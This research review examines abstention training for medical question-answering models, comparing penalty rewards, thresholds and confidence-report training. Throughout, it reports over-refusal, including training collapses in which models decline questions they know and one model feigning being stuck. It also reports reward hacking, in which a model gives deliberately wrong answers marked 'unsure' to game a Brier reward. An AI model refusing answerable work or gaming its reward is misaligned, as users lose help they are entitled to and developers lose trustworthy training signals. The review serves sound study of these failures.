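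Declining every question scores better than all four models once the penalty exceeds about 6.7. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of about 100 for medical diagnosis, and at that level a model this weak should decline every question.

### Do the abstentions fall on hard questions?

Mohamadi and colleagues identified the questions on which a penalised model abstained in at least half of its 16 attempts. They then checked how often the unpenalised model, which almost never abstains, had answered the same questions correctly. The last column below is calculated from their figures and the unpenalised model's overall accuracy of 50.1%.

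| λ | MedMCQA questions declined, of 4,183 | Unpenalised model right on these | Unpenalised model right on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,020 | 37.6% | 62% |
| 2 | 3,448 | 43.6% | 80% |
| 5 | 3,958 | 47.6% | 94% |

The questions the penalised models declined were harder than the ones they answered. On MedQA, the model trained with a penalty of 1 declined 292 questions. The unpenalised model got 36% of those right, compared with about 57% of the others.

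But much of this abstention is over-refusal. Of the 2,020 MedMCQA questions declined at a penalty of 1, the unpenalised model would have answered about 760 correctly, some of them by luck. If we assume, as a rough approximation, that the model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random, its 62% error rate on the declined questions means that it guessed on 83% of them and guessed correctly on 21% of them. More than half of the correct answers lost would therefore have been guesses. Clinicians who type open questions give the model no options to guess from, so abstaining on those questions should lose fewer correct answers than abstaining on exam questions.

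In mathematics, abstentions were far more concentrated on questions the model was likely to get wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on competition problems, and at a penalty of 1 it declined 154 of 2,538. The version trained without the penalty got 65% of the declined problems wrong, compared with 11% of all the problems, so errors were almost six times as common among those it declined. On MedMCQA, errors were only a quarter more common among declined questions (62% against 50%). The models and their sizes differ, but the subject probably matters too. Working through a proof can expose a mistake by leading to a contradiction, which doesn't happen when a model misremembers a drug name.

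The penalised models make fewer errors on MedMCQA almost entirely because they withhold answers, rather than because they answer better. The unpenalised model makes 50 errors per 100 questions. The model trained with a penalty of 1 abstains on 46 of every 100, and the unpenalised model gets about 62% of those 46 wrong. Removing those 29 errors from the unpenalised model's total leaves 21, and the penalised model made 22. At a penalty of 2, the same calculation predicts 5.4 errors per 100, and the model made 5.2. If the penalty taught the model only what to withhold, a filter outside the model might work as well.

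### Results from two other models

Jha and colleagues trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on about 8,000 MedMCQA questions. The table shows the results for each abstention reward, with the equivalent penalty λ. It also shows each model's results before training, with the option to abstain.

| Model | Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, before training | – | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
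| Granite | −0.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite | −0.25 | 0.6 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| Granite | 0 | 1 | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Granite | 0.3 | 1.86 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen, before training | – | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen | −0.5 | 0.33 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Qwen | −0.25 | 0.6 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen | 0 | 1 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| Qwen | 0.3 | 1.86 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

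The test set has about 100 questions, so the margin of error is ten percentage points for a share near 50% and six for a share near 10%. Two shares near 50% have to differ by about 14 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

Jha and colleagues found two reductions in errors that are unlikely to be due to chance. Granite's errors fell from 49% to 6% with an abstention reward of 0, and Qwen's fell from 27% to 10% with a reward of 0.3. Granite lost 0.7 right answers for each error it avoided, and Qwen lost about one. The paper concludes that rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 consistently reduce wrong answers, but its other results in that range don't support this. At −0.25, Granite's errors fell by two points and Qwen's rose by six, both well within the margin of error. At 0, Qwen made as many errors as before training and gave ten fewer right answers per 100 questions.

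The same reward produced very different coverage in different models. With 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the Granite model answered 21% of questions, Mohamadi and colleagues' Qwen3-1.7B answered 54%, and Qwen-3-4B answered 83%. A more accurate model should answer more, which may explain why Qwen-3-4B answered the most. Accuracy can't explain the gap between the other two, which were about equally accurate when they answered everything. The two teams used different prompts and training settings, and Jha and colleagues also told the model to answer only if certain. A penalty that works for one model may therefore not suit another, or even the same model under a different prompt.

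#### Teaching "I don't know" first

Jha and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning before the reward training on MedMCQA. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know". In another, based on R-Tuning, they replaced the answers to questions that the model had got wrong. These are the results for Granite with an abstention reward of −0.25:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional accuracy |
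|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 50% |
| Random "I don't know" labels, then reward | 39% | 40% | 21% | 49% |
| "I don't know" on its own errors, then reward | 47% | 45% | 8% | 51% |

Training on random labels tripled the number of abstentions but left conditional accuracy at about 48%, the same as before training. The model had learned to decline more often without learning which questions to decline. Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 across six settings increased the abstention rate from 3% to 73%, but conditional accuracy never rose above 49%.

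When the labels marked the model's own errors, the abstention rate stayed between 4% and 8% at every reward from −0.5 to 0.1. Jha and colleagues say this version did worse than the one with random labels because about 60% of its replies were "I don't know" after fine-tuning and it could not recover. But their table shows that it did recover on MedMCQA, where it declined only 8% of questions. Per 100 questions, it gave eight more right answers and five more wrong answers than the version with random labels. Its average score under the reward used in training was 0, compared with −0.06 for the version with random labels. That difference is within the margin of error, so the data don't support ranking one version above the other.

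After training on random labels and then with an abstention reward of 0.1, Qwen answered 51% of questions correctly and 28% incorrectly, and abstained on 21%. It made as many errors as before training and gave 14 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. The random-label step had produced some abstentions on open-ended mathematics, but there is no sign that it helped on medical multiple-choice questions, where both models already abstained occasionally.

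### Would a threshold on an untrained model do as well?

A developer can skip abstention training, let the model answer every question, and withhold the answers with the lowest confidence. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) gives an early medical example using Flan-PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter model on which Google built Med-PaLM. The model answered each MedQA question 41 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how many attempts agreed on an answer. When they withheld the 45% of answers with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest was 82.5%, compared with 67.6% when the model answered every question.

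That is 45 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 45 withheld per 100 questions. Jha and colleagues' best Qwen model gave 48 right and 10 wrong answers and abstained on 41. Before training, with no option to abstain, it had answered 67.5% of questions correctly. The match is partly a coincidence, since the exams and models differ, but a simple threshold had already produced much the same trade-off in 2023, using 41 attempts per question.

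Another signal takes less compute because it needs only one attempt. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each letter, and many providers let developers read these probabilities. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared them with the confidence that models state when asked. They gave nine models 2,522 MedQA questions in mid-2024 and used the AUROC to measure how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

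Stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.70. It was nearly always at least 80%, in multiples of five, and GPT-3.5's median was 100%. The probability each model assigned to the answer's letter scored between 0.70 and 0.87, higher than stated confidence for every model.

Bentegeac and colleagues also report the shares of right and wrong answers that fell above each model's best cut-off. We can use these shares to calculate the effect of withholding the other answers, and compare it with the penalty-trained Qwen3-1.7B's results on the same exam.

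| Method, on MedQA | Accuracy when answering everything | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost per error avoided | Same, declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained with λ = 2 | 52.5% | 26% | 19% | 7% | 0.83 | 1.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, letter probability | 56.5% | 30% | 25% | 5% | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| Flan-PaLM, agreement of 41 attempts | 67.6% | 55% | 45% | 10% | 0.97 | 2.1 |
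| GPT-4o, letter probability | 89% | 72% | 70% | 1% | 1.95 | 8.1 |

Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no abstention training, lost as much coverage for each error it avoided as the trained Qwen model did. The comparison somewhat favors Phi-3-Mini because it is about twice as large and because Bentegeac and colleagues chose each threshold on the same questions they used to score it. But nothing in the table suggests that penalty training teaches a model to use a signal that a plain threshold misses.

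The last two columns also show that confidence becomes more useful as models improve. GPT-4o's cut-off lost almost two right answers for each error it avoided, about a quarter as many as declining questions at random would lose. It still lost more right answers than it avoided errors because a model that is right 89% of the time has few errors left to avoid.

Letter probabilities have serious limits in a clinic. They exist only when the answer is a single letter, not a paragraph of advice. At the time of the study, Claude and Gemini did not provide them. On an exam from mainland China, the scores of two of the smaller models fell to 0.56 and 0.59, close to useless. Developers also can't read the numbers as true probabilities. GPT-4o's best cut-off rounds to 100%, and 66% of the answers below it were still right. A penalty of 9 calls for a threshold of 90%, but a 90% cut-off on these probabilities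 would accept many answers that are less than 90% likely to be right. Developers have to set the cut-off using questions with known answers, preferably ones like those the model will face.

Offering an untrained model the option to abstain is simpler still, but much less reliable. In one test by Machcha and colleagues, an untrained Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters got 48% of medical questions right. When they added an option to abstain, it declined 22% of the questions, losing 10.6 right answers per 100 questions and avoiding 11.6 errors, about the same as declining at random. With worked examples in the prompt, it declined only 1%. The four-billion-parameter model in the same family was more selective, declining 9% of questions, with two right answers lost and six errors avoided per 100.

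#### Filters that check the question

Some filters decide before the model has written anything. Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*, built one for a system that answers questions on women's health from a library of clinical guidelines. It works in three steps:

1. An existing model turns the question into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning.
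2. A small trained network reduces that list to a single number, called the energy.
3. If the energy is low, the system answers. If it is high, the system abstains or refers the question to a person.

Training lowers the energy of questions that the guidelines cover and raises the energy of questions they don't. The hardest uncovered questions were made by swapping a few words in covered ones, such as "prostate" for "uterus" or the prostate marker PSA for the ovarian marker CA-125. The easier ones included general-knowledge questions and questions from MedMCQA, which this system is supposed to decline.

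On hard cases, the energy filter had an AUROC of 0.96, and an ordinary classifier trained on the same data had 0.95. When the cut-off was set to classify 95% of one kind of question correctly, the energy filter misclassified 23.5% of the other kind and the ordinary classifier misclassified 33.1%. The energy score had no advantage on easy cases. The choice of training examples mattered far more than the type of filter. When Shankar and colleagues trained the energy filter on easy cases alone, its AUROC on a mixed test fell from 0.97 to 0.79.

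*The Energy to Say No*, a workshop paper on a similar filter, reports a larger advantage on hard cases, with an AUROC of 0.946 against 0.895. But the filter's false-positive rate on those cases was 41.3%, compared with 23.5% in the other study, so a developer can't assume that either rate will hold for a new set of questions.

These filters solve a different problem from a penalty for wrong answers. Obstetric guidelines cover the dose of magnesium sulphate in pre-eclampsia, so a filter would let a question about it through whether or not the model gets the dose right. A filter could work alongside a confidence threshold, but it can't replace one.

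### Is it better to train for accuracy and add a threshold?

Direct comparisons between penalty training and thresholds come from outside medicine. Mohamadi and colleagues compared penalty-trained models with a model trained to report its confidence on math problems. They did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the penalty-trained models led by 1.5 points per 100 problems at a penalty of 1, by about 4 at penalties of 2 and 5, and by 18.6 at a penalty of 10.

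Part of that last gap comes from the choice of cut-off. At a penalty of 10, the formula gives a cut-off of 91%, and the confidence-trained model then answered so few problems that it scored about 17 points, compared with 35 for the penalty-trained model. With the 83% cut-off used for a penalty of 5, it would have scored about 23. A developer who chose the cut-off by testing several on practice questions would have closed about a third of the gap, but the penalty-trained model would still have scored higher.

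A larger study reached a different result on short factual questions. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters on three sets of general-knowledge questions. They compared TruthRL, which uses a ternary reward, with thresholds on the same models, setting each threshold so that both methods answered the same share of questions.

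When both methods answered the same share of questions, 27% of TruthRL's answers were wrong on average, compared with 31% for untrained models that declined to answer when their semantic entropy was above a threshold. Semantic entropy estimates a model's doubt by grouping ten sampled answers by meaning and measuring how scattered they are.

Zhang and colleagues then worked out why TruthRL gave fewer wrong answers than the threshold at the same coverage. A method can do this only by correcting more of the model's answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. The starting models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those that the threshold declined. The two methods therefore chose what to withhold about equally well, and TruthRL led only because reward training had also improved its answers.

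This suggests training the model for accuracy alone, then adding a confidence threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else. They measured confidence with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the answer is right. The share of wrong answers fell to 26%, slightly below TruthRL's. Across three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards, the method won 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points. All of that advantage came from one model that reasons at length before it answers. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points.

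The recipe also keeps coverage adjustable after training. Abstention training sets coverage during training, and in this study the reward was a poor way to control it. When Zhang and colleagues changed TruthRL's abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5, coverage moved by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. But in Mohamadi and colleagues' medical runs, coverage fell from 54% to 7% as the penalty rose from 1 to 5. Part of the reason may be that their version of the algorithm doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, a step that can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. That can't be the whole explanation, since Jha and colleagues used ordinary GRPO, which includes that step, and still saw large changes.

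Training for accuracy can also damage the confidence signal that the threshold relies on. In one of the three models, a Llama, several confidence measures became clearly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones after training. The probe held up because Zhang and colleagues refitted it on the trained model. A hospital would need to refit the probe after every update, using questions with known answers.

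Neither medical experiment includes this comparison, but it would be easy to make with Mohamadi and colleagues' models and would need no further training. Their unpenalised model has already been trained for accuracy, and because it is open, the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters are available. One could use these to withhold its least confident answers until it answers 54, 21 and 7% of MedMCQA questions, and then compare its errors with those of the three penalised models.

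## Why can training produce a model that refuses almost everything, and what prevents it?

Two of the medical training runs produced models that abstained on almost every question. Mohamadi and colleagues' model abstained on 99.6% of MedMCQA questions when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 10. Jha and colleagues' Granite model abstained on every test question when abstaining earned 0.3 points. Abstaining on everything is rational if no question clears the answering threshold, because it then earns the most points. It is a collapse if the model declines questions that it could answer well enough to gain points. A lower penalty or a more knowledgeable model ends rational abstention, while a collapse requires a different training method.

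### Were the silent medical models right to decline?

The direct test is to make a model that refuses almost everything answer anyway, then compare its accuracy on each question with the threshold. Neither medical study did this, but their other results allow a rough check.

With a penalty of 10, answering raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 90.9% chance of being right. Mohamadi and colleagues consider the model's refusal to answer consistent with this threshold, because none of their medical models had a conditional accuracy above 87%. But conditional accuracy is an average, so it can include questions that a model almost always gets right. The model trained with a penalty of 5 answered about 225 questions in most of its attempts, and the unpenalised model gets about 94% of those right. At a penalty of 10, answering them would gain about 0.3 points each, or less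 than 2 points per 100 questions on the whole exam. This gain is small, and the margin over 90.9% could be due to chance, so refusing to answer was at least close to the best policy.

Granite's abstention is harder to justify. With an abstention reward of 0.3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 65%. When abstaining earned 0, the same model answered 21% of questions and got 71% of those right, which is above the threshold but based on only about 21 answers. Qwen3-1.7B is a better comparison because it was about as accurate as Granite when answering everything. Trained with a penalty of 2, which sets a slightly higher threshold of 67%, it still answered 21% of questions and got three quarters of those right. Granite should also have been able to exceed its threshold on some questions, so its abstention looks more like a collapse.

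The clearest case comes from logic puzzles whose characters either always lie or always tell the truth. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on these puzzles. With a penalty of 20 points per error, it learned to abstain on every puzzle, which scores 0. The model trained with a 10-point penalty averages 0.56 points per puzzle when scored with the 20-point penalty, so training at the higher penalty missed a much better policy that Qwen3-1.7B could learn.

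### How the reward and the KL term lose their force

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues) explains how such a collapse can happen. In this analysis, the model answers a question with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^−v), where v is a number the network computes from the question, and training moves v up or down. The model answers 50% of the time when v is 0, 98% when v is 4 and 2% when v is −4.

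If the answer has a probability q of being right, answering earns m = q − λ(1 − q) points on average. Abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is σ(v) × m. A small increase in v changes this by

σ′(v) × m, where σ′(v) = σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)).

The factor σ′(v) peaks at 0.25, when the model answers half the time, and shrinks towards zero as either choice becomes nearly certain. If a model answers only once in 10,000 attempts, there are almost no answers for the reward to score, so the reward can hardly change the model's behaviour.

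The KL term is supposed to pull the policy back towards the starting model. For a choice between two actions, the KL divergence changes with the answer probability at the rate v − v₀, where v₀ is the starting value of v. The answer probability in turn changes with v at the rate σ′(v). The KL term therefore pulls v back with a force of

β × σ′(v) × (v₀ − v),

which contains the same vanishing factor. The table applies both formulas to a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, with λ at 5, β at 0.01 and v₀ at 2. Answering this question earns 0.4 points on average, so both forces should favour answering.

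| v | Chance of answering | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.042 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.0071 | 0.0011 |
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.00013 | 0.00003 |

Both forces do favour answering, but by the last row the push from the reward is about 300 times weaker than at the start.

Training can lower v even on a question worth answering because questions share parameters. If the network had a separate, freely adjustable v for every question, each would settle on the right side of the threshold, apart from a few borderline cases. Suppose instead that a model with shared parameters gets 30 training questions right 90% of the time and another 70 right only 20% of the time. With a penalty of 5, each easy question earns 0.4 points on average and each hard one loses 3.8. Lowering a parameter that all the questions share stops the losses quickly,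 but it also makes the model decline the easy questions. By the time the model stops losing points on the hard questions, the updates that would make it answer the easy ones again are too weak to matter.

Che and colleagues show that, for the policies they analyse, a collapse needs three conditions together:

- answering every question loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ);
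- all questions share a confidence signal with a limited range, so the network can separate easy questions from hard ones only slowly;
- abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

The KL term also does little to discourage a model from never answering. If the starting model answers 88% of the time, a model that never answers has a KL divergence of −ln 0.12, or about 2.1. With β at 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 points per question, while answering everything in the example above loses 2.5. Swapping the two policies in the KL formula would make the penalty for never answering infinite. Che and colleagues derive that the answer rate would then stay above a floor proportional to β, but their language-model experiments test a different remedy.

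A developer could easily miss the collapse into refusal. The average reward starts below zero and climbs towards zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve looks like steady improvement. The problem is visible only in a plot of coverage, the share of questions the model answers. A model that stops answering also stops learning medicine, because it gets feedback on whether an answer is right only when it gives one.

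### How group normalisation can erase the penalty

He and colleagues found that when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO cancels changes in the penalty because it divides by the spread of rewards. Che and colleagues analyze what happens once answers become so rare that a group seldom contains more than one.

Suppose a group of eight has one wrong answer and seven abstentions. With a penalty of 9, the wrong answer scores 7.9 points below the group average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation of 3.0 gives −2.65. With a penalty of 1, the wrong answer is 0.9 points below the average and the standard deviation is 0.33, again giving −2.65. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. Right and wrong answers therefore carry equal weight, as if the penalty were 1, and the confidence threshold for answering falls to 50% whatever penalty the developer chose.

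A penalty of 9 is meant to stop answers that are less than 90% likely to be right. In groups like these, training encourages an answer that is only 60% likely to be right, even though such an answer loses 3 points on average. When answers are common in a group, training still discourages such answers. The two effects balance at about one answer per group, so the number of replies per group determines how often the model answers such questions. This error is dangerous in a clinical model because it allows the answers that the high penalty was supposed to prevent.

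Leaving out the division restores the penalty but does not prevent a collapse. Discarding groups in which every reply earns the same reward, as some training methods do, does not help either. If a model answers once in 1,000 attempts, 99.2% of its groups of eight replies contain only abstentions. Discarding those groups makes each update larger, but training then requires generating far more replies to find usable groups, so the expected update per generated reply stays the same.

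Che and colleagues tested these predictions by training a small decision layer on top of a frozen Qwen model. Once answers were rare, the push was the same at penalties of 1, 4 and 9. The answer rate below which the penalty stopped mattering fell by a factor of 3.8 when the group size rose from 64 to 256, close to the predicted factor of 4.

### A collapse in ten steps

The main experiment trained all 1.5 billion parameters of a Qwen2.5 model on short trivia questions. Che and colleagues mixed questions the model usually got right with ones it usually got wrong, so that answering everything lost points. They allowed only two choices for the first piece of text in each reply, one that began an answer and one that refused, so they could calculate the exact probability of answering. Their algorithm did not divide by the spread, so that step cannot have caused the result.

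The researchers then tracked 500 other questions that the model could reliably answer correctly. Before training, the median probability of answering these was 1.000. In all three runs, it fell to 0.008 or less within ten steps and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. The model had not lost the ability to answer, since it got 94 to 97% of these questions right throughout training when it was forced to answer.

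A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL term and the random choices. The median probability stayed at 1.000 in all three repeats. Losses on questions the model did not know had therefore made it decline questions it did know. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below 0.000000001. In the control, the reward gradient was 108 at the same step.

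A single run with a seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, although this model was more cautious at the start, answering only about half of the questions it knew. It answered almost nothing for some 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65 because the model still declined many questions. A recovery this late would not help most developers. Mohamadi and colleagues report their medical models at step 150, and Jha and colleagues trained for at most 500 steps.

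These experiments show that a real language model can collapse, but they were designed to cause a collapse. The researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points, and they made the model decide whether to answer before it had written any reasoning. All the models came from one family, and none of the questions were medical. Free-text refusals, which can come at any point in a reply, remain untested.

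### Do the medical results fit the theory?

We can check the average-accuracy condition by comparing λ with the break-even penalty, which is the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Answering everything loses points when λ is larger than this. The table shows the break-even penalty calculated from each model's accuracy before penalty training, and groups the abstention rates after training by whether λ was above or below it.

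| Model | Accuracy before | Break-even penalty | Abstention, λ below it | Abstention, λ above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B | 47% | 0.88 | 0%, 7% | 78%, 100% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 68% | 2.1 | 0%, 6.5%, 16%, 41% | not tested |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 0.92 | 0% | 46%, 79%, 93%, 99.6% |

Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the penalty passed the model's break-even point. Qwen-3-4B's penalty stayed below its break-even point, and the model never came close to abstaining on every question. Both results fit the break-even explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The test had only about 100 questions, so Granite's true break-even penalty could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.3. A model that simply applied its threshold would also abstain more as the penalty rose.

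The results for Qwen3-1.7B do not fit a simple version of the theory, in which low average accuracy is enough to make a model refuse almost everything. Answering every question lost points at penalties of 1, 2 and 5, but none of the models trained with those penalties was refusing almost everything after 150 steps. At a penalty of 1, answering everything lost very few points because the model's 48% accuracy was just below the 50% needed to break even. At penalties of 2 and 5, it lost many more, yet the models kept answering some of the easier questions.

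Mohamadi and colleagues switched the KL term off for the logic puzzles and do not state a setting for the medical runs. If it was off there too, those runs do not test whether a KL term prevents collapse. But the theory predicts that coverage will collapse with or without the term, so its survival in the medical runs is still evidence that low average accuracy alone does not cause a collapse within 150 steps.

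One likely reason is that the medical models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a letter, so they could base the choice on whatever they had worked out instead of on one signal with a limited range. Che and colleagues' analysis finds that policies without such a limit avoid refusing almost everything. It's also possible that the medical models were still heading that way, since the published results give their coverage only at step 150.

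A model that refuses almost everything early in training can recover if training continues. With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier logic puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to about 10% by step 300, so stopping at step 80 would have left a nearly useless model.

Some unjustified abstention remained after the recovery, though. In three of the most extreme examples, the unpenalised model solved the puzzle in 98 to 100% of attempts, well above the 91% threshold, but the penalty-10 model still abstained in 69 to 78% of its attempts. In one transcript, the penalty-10 model followed the same steps as the unpenalised model, then stopped just before the solution and wrote that it was stuck.

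Larger models may also learn to refuse almost everything. The best model in Mohamadi and colleagues' prompting test got 94% of MedQA right, so it would break even by answering every question if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 16. They suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, at which even that model would lose points overall by answering everything. On the harder questions of AA-Omniscience, most frontier models already score below zero at a penalty of 1. Che and colleagues infer that penalty training on such questions would at first push these models towards refusing, provided that a sharp confidence threshold determines when they refuse.

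#### Why TruthRL and TIAR did not collapse

TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) and TIAR both use rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and neither produced a model that refuses almost everything. Pan and colleagues report that TruthRL reduced hallucinations by 19.1%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with TruthRL still answered 73% of TriviaQA questions.

Che and colleagues offer three explanations. With a penalty of 1, group normalisation has no chosen penalty to distort. The training questions may also have been easy enough that answering all of them gained points. Finally, the average reward may rise even while a model collapses, but coverage of 73% rules out a collapse in the TriviaQA model. Question difficulty is the explanation most worth checking, because Pan and colleagues say that many of their training questions were beyond the models' knowledge.

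### When the model never tries abstaining

The factor σ′(v) is just as small when a model almost always answers as when it almost never answers, so a model that never abstains can get stuck in the same way. It produces no abstentions for the reward to reinforce.

This happened to Granite on open-ended mathematics, where it abstained on 0.03% of problems before training and on none afterwards. At the starting rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight replies contains an abstention, so a higher reward for abstaining would have made little difference.

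On MedMCQA, "I don't know" was one of the listed options, and Granite chose it 6.6% of the time before training. If those abstentions were spread evenly, about 42% of groups would contain at least one. Free clinical text has no list of options, so a model trained on it may have the same problem Granite had in mathematics.

Jha and colleagues tried to solve this with supervised fine-tuning before the reward training. The table shows the results on the mathematics problems.

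| Training | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% | 54% | 0.03% |
| Reward only | −0.25 | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Random "I don't know" labels, then reward | −0.5 | 35% | 26% | 39% |
| "I don't know" on its own errors, then reward | −0.5 | 21% | 34% | 44% |

Both kinds of fine-tuning produced abstentions, but they eliminated far more right answers than errors. Compared with reward training alone, fine-tuning with random labels led to eight fewer errors and 31 fewer right answers per 100 problems. Fine-tuning with labels on the model's own errors led to 45 fewer right answers and no reduction in errors.

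Fine-tuning can also make a model abstain on almost every question. When the "I don't know" labels were on questions the model had got wrong, raising the abstention reward from −0.95 to 0 increased abstention from 5% to 96%. The few answers it still gave were wrong about as often as they were right, so it was no more reliable than the original model, which answered everything. Jha and colleagues suggest labelling fewer training examples "I don't know" (10 to 20% if the examples are chosen at random, 20 to 30% if they are the model's errors), but they have not tested this.

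### Reweighting abstentions and asking again

TIAR keeps abstention as an action but adjusts its training signal to the difficulty of the question. Pan and colleagues first built this adjustment into the reward. On hard questions, the higher reward for abstaining raised the group average, which weakened the signal for the few right answers, and accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with TruthRL. They therefore add the adjustment after normalisation, where it affects only abstentions.

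TIAR's adjustment could slow a collapse at an early stage. If a group of eight responses has one correct answer and seven abstentions, standard GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of −0.38, and TIAR lowers it to −1.38. But the adjustment needs both an answer and an abstention in the same group, so it has no effect on a model that already abstains every time or one that never abstains. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that reweighting can fully solve the problem, because the gradients vanish anyway.

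The method may also be fragile. Full-strength and half-strength adjustments worked, but at 0.3 of full strength both accuracy and the quality of abstentions fell sharply. Pan and colleagues suggest that a weak adjustment destabilises training without giving a useful signal. But they ran each setting only once, for 20 steps, so the drop could equally be due to chance.

A developer can also recover some answers without further training by asking again whenever the model abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on the logic puzzles, using the model trained at a penalty of 1. With up to 64 attempts, right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and wrong or unreadable replies rose from 3% to 7%. Gaining 15 right answers for four more failures is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is below about 3.8 points, with a right answer worth 1, so this is a poor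 way to handle questions about doses. It also wouldn't rescue a fully collapsed model, because at an answer probability of 0.00002 the program would need about 50,000 attempts to get one answer.

### Training a confidence report

Another remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model reports its confidence with every answer, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment, and a program applies the threshold when the model is in use. Che and colleagues recommend this approach, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed one such method, RLCR.

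The reward for the report has to make honesty the best policy. A scoring rule that does this is called proper, and the Brier score is a common example. If the model reports confidence c, it earns 1 − (1 − c)² when the answer is right and 1 − c² when it is wrong. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score is

q × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − q) × (1 − c²) = 1 − q + 2qc − c².

The slope with respect to c is 2(q − c). It is positive when the report is too low, negative when it is too high and zero when c equals q, so an honest report earns the most reward.

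This kind of training does not collapse in the same way because the model always answers, so the slope contains no factor for the chance of answering. If a model is right 90% of the time but reports 0% confidence, the slope is 1.8, which pushes its reported confidence up strongly. A model that is allowed to decline and has stopped answering gets almost no push to start again.

#### Why honesty alone is not enough

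A model trained only on the Brier score can raise its reward by giving worse answers. If it is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence, it earns 0.79 on average. If it writes nonsense and reports 0%, it earns a perfect 1. When An and Xu removed the reward for correct answers, their model did something similar, giving scattered wrong answers and marking them "unsure".

A separate reward for correctness fixes this. With 2 extra points for a right answer, the honest model averages 1.39, while nonsense answers still earn 1. Che and colleagues show that the correctness reward has to be larger than 1. At exactly 1, a model that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence receives no push to improve. Wu and colleagues' confidence reward is this borderline case because it equals a Brier score plus 1 point for a right answer, minus a constant.

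The developer also has to make the score vary with the reported confidence over the whole range, including below the answering threshold, where the program withholds the answer anyway. If every report below the threshold gets the same score, training has no signal for improving those reports. In Che and colleagues' simulations, such a flat score left the learned confidence almost exactly at the threshold, and at some settings the model answered when it should have abstained.

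#### What confidence training achieved

Che and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on the trivia mix that had caused the collapse. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of the model's reported confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run at seven billion parameters ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a squared error of 0.05. Both models had stopped answering when trained with an abstain action.

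But a small added layer read these confidences from the model's internal activations, rather than the model stating them in words. When a model writes its confidence as text, part of the old problem can return, because a model that nearly always writes "0%" rarely produces another number for the reward to score. Che and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, since language models usually start out overconfident.

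RLCR trains the model's stated confidence. When Mohamadi and colleagues compared it with penalty training in mathematics, RLCR lost much more coverage at a penalty of 10. Right answers tended to have higher stated confidence than wrong ones, but some wrong answers had high confidence and many right ones fell below the strict threshold. A hospital that needs high thresholds would therefore give up some coverage to protect against collapse.

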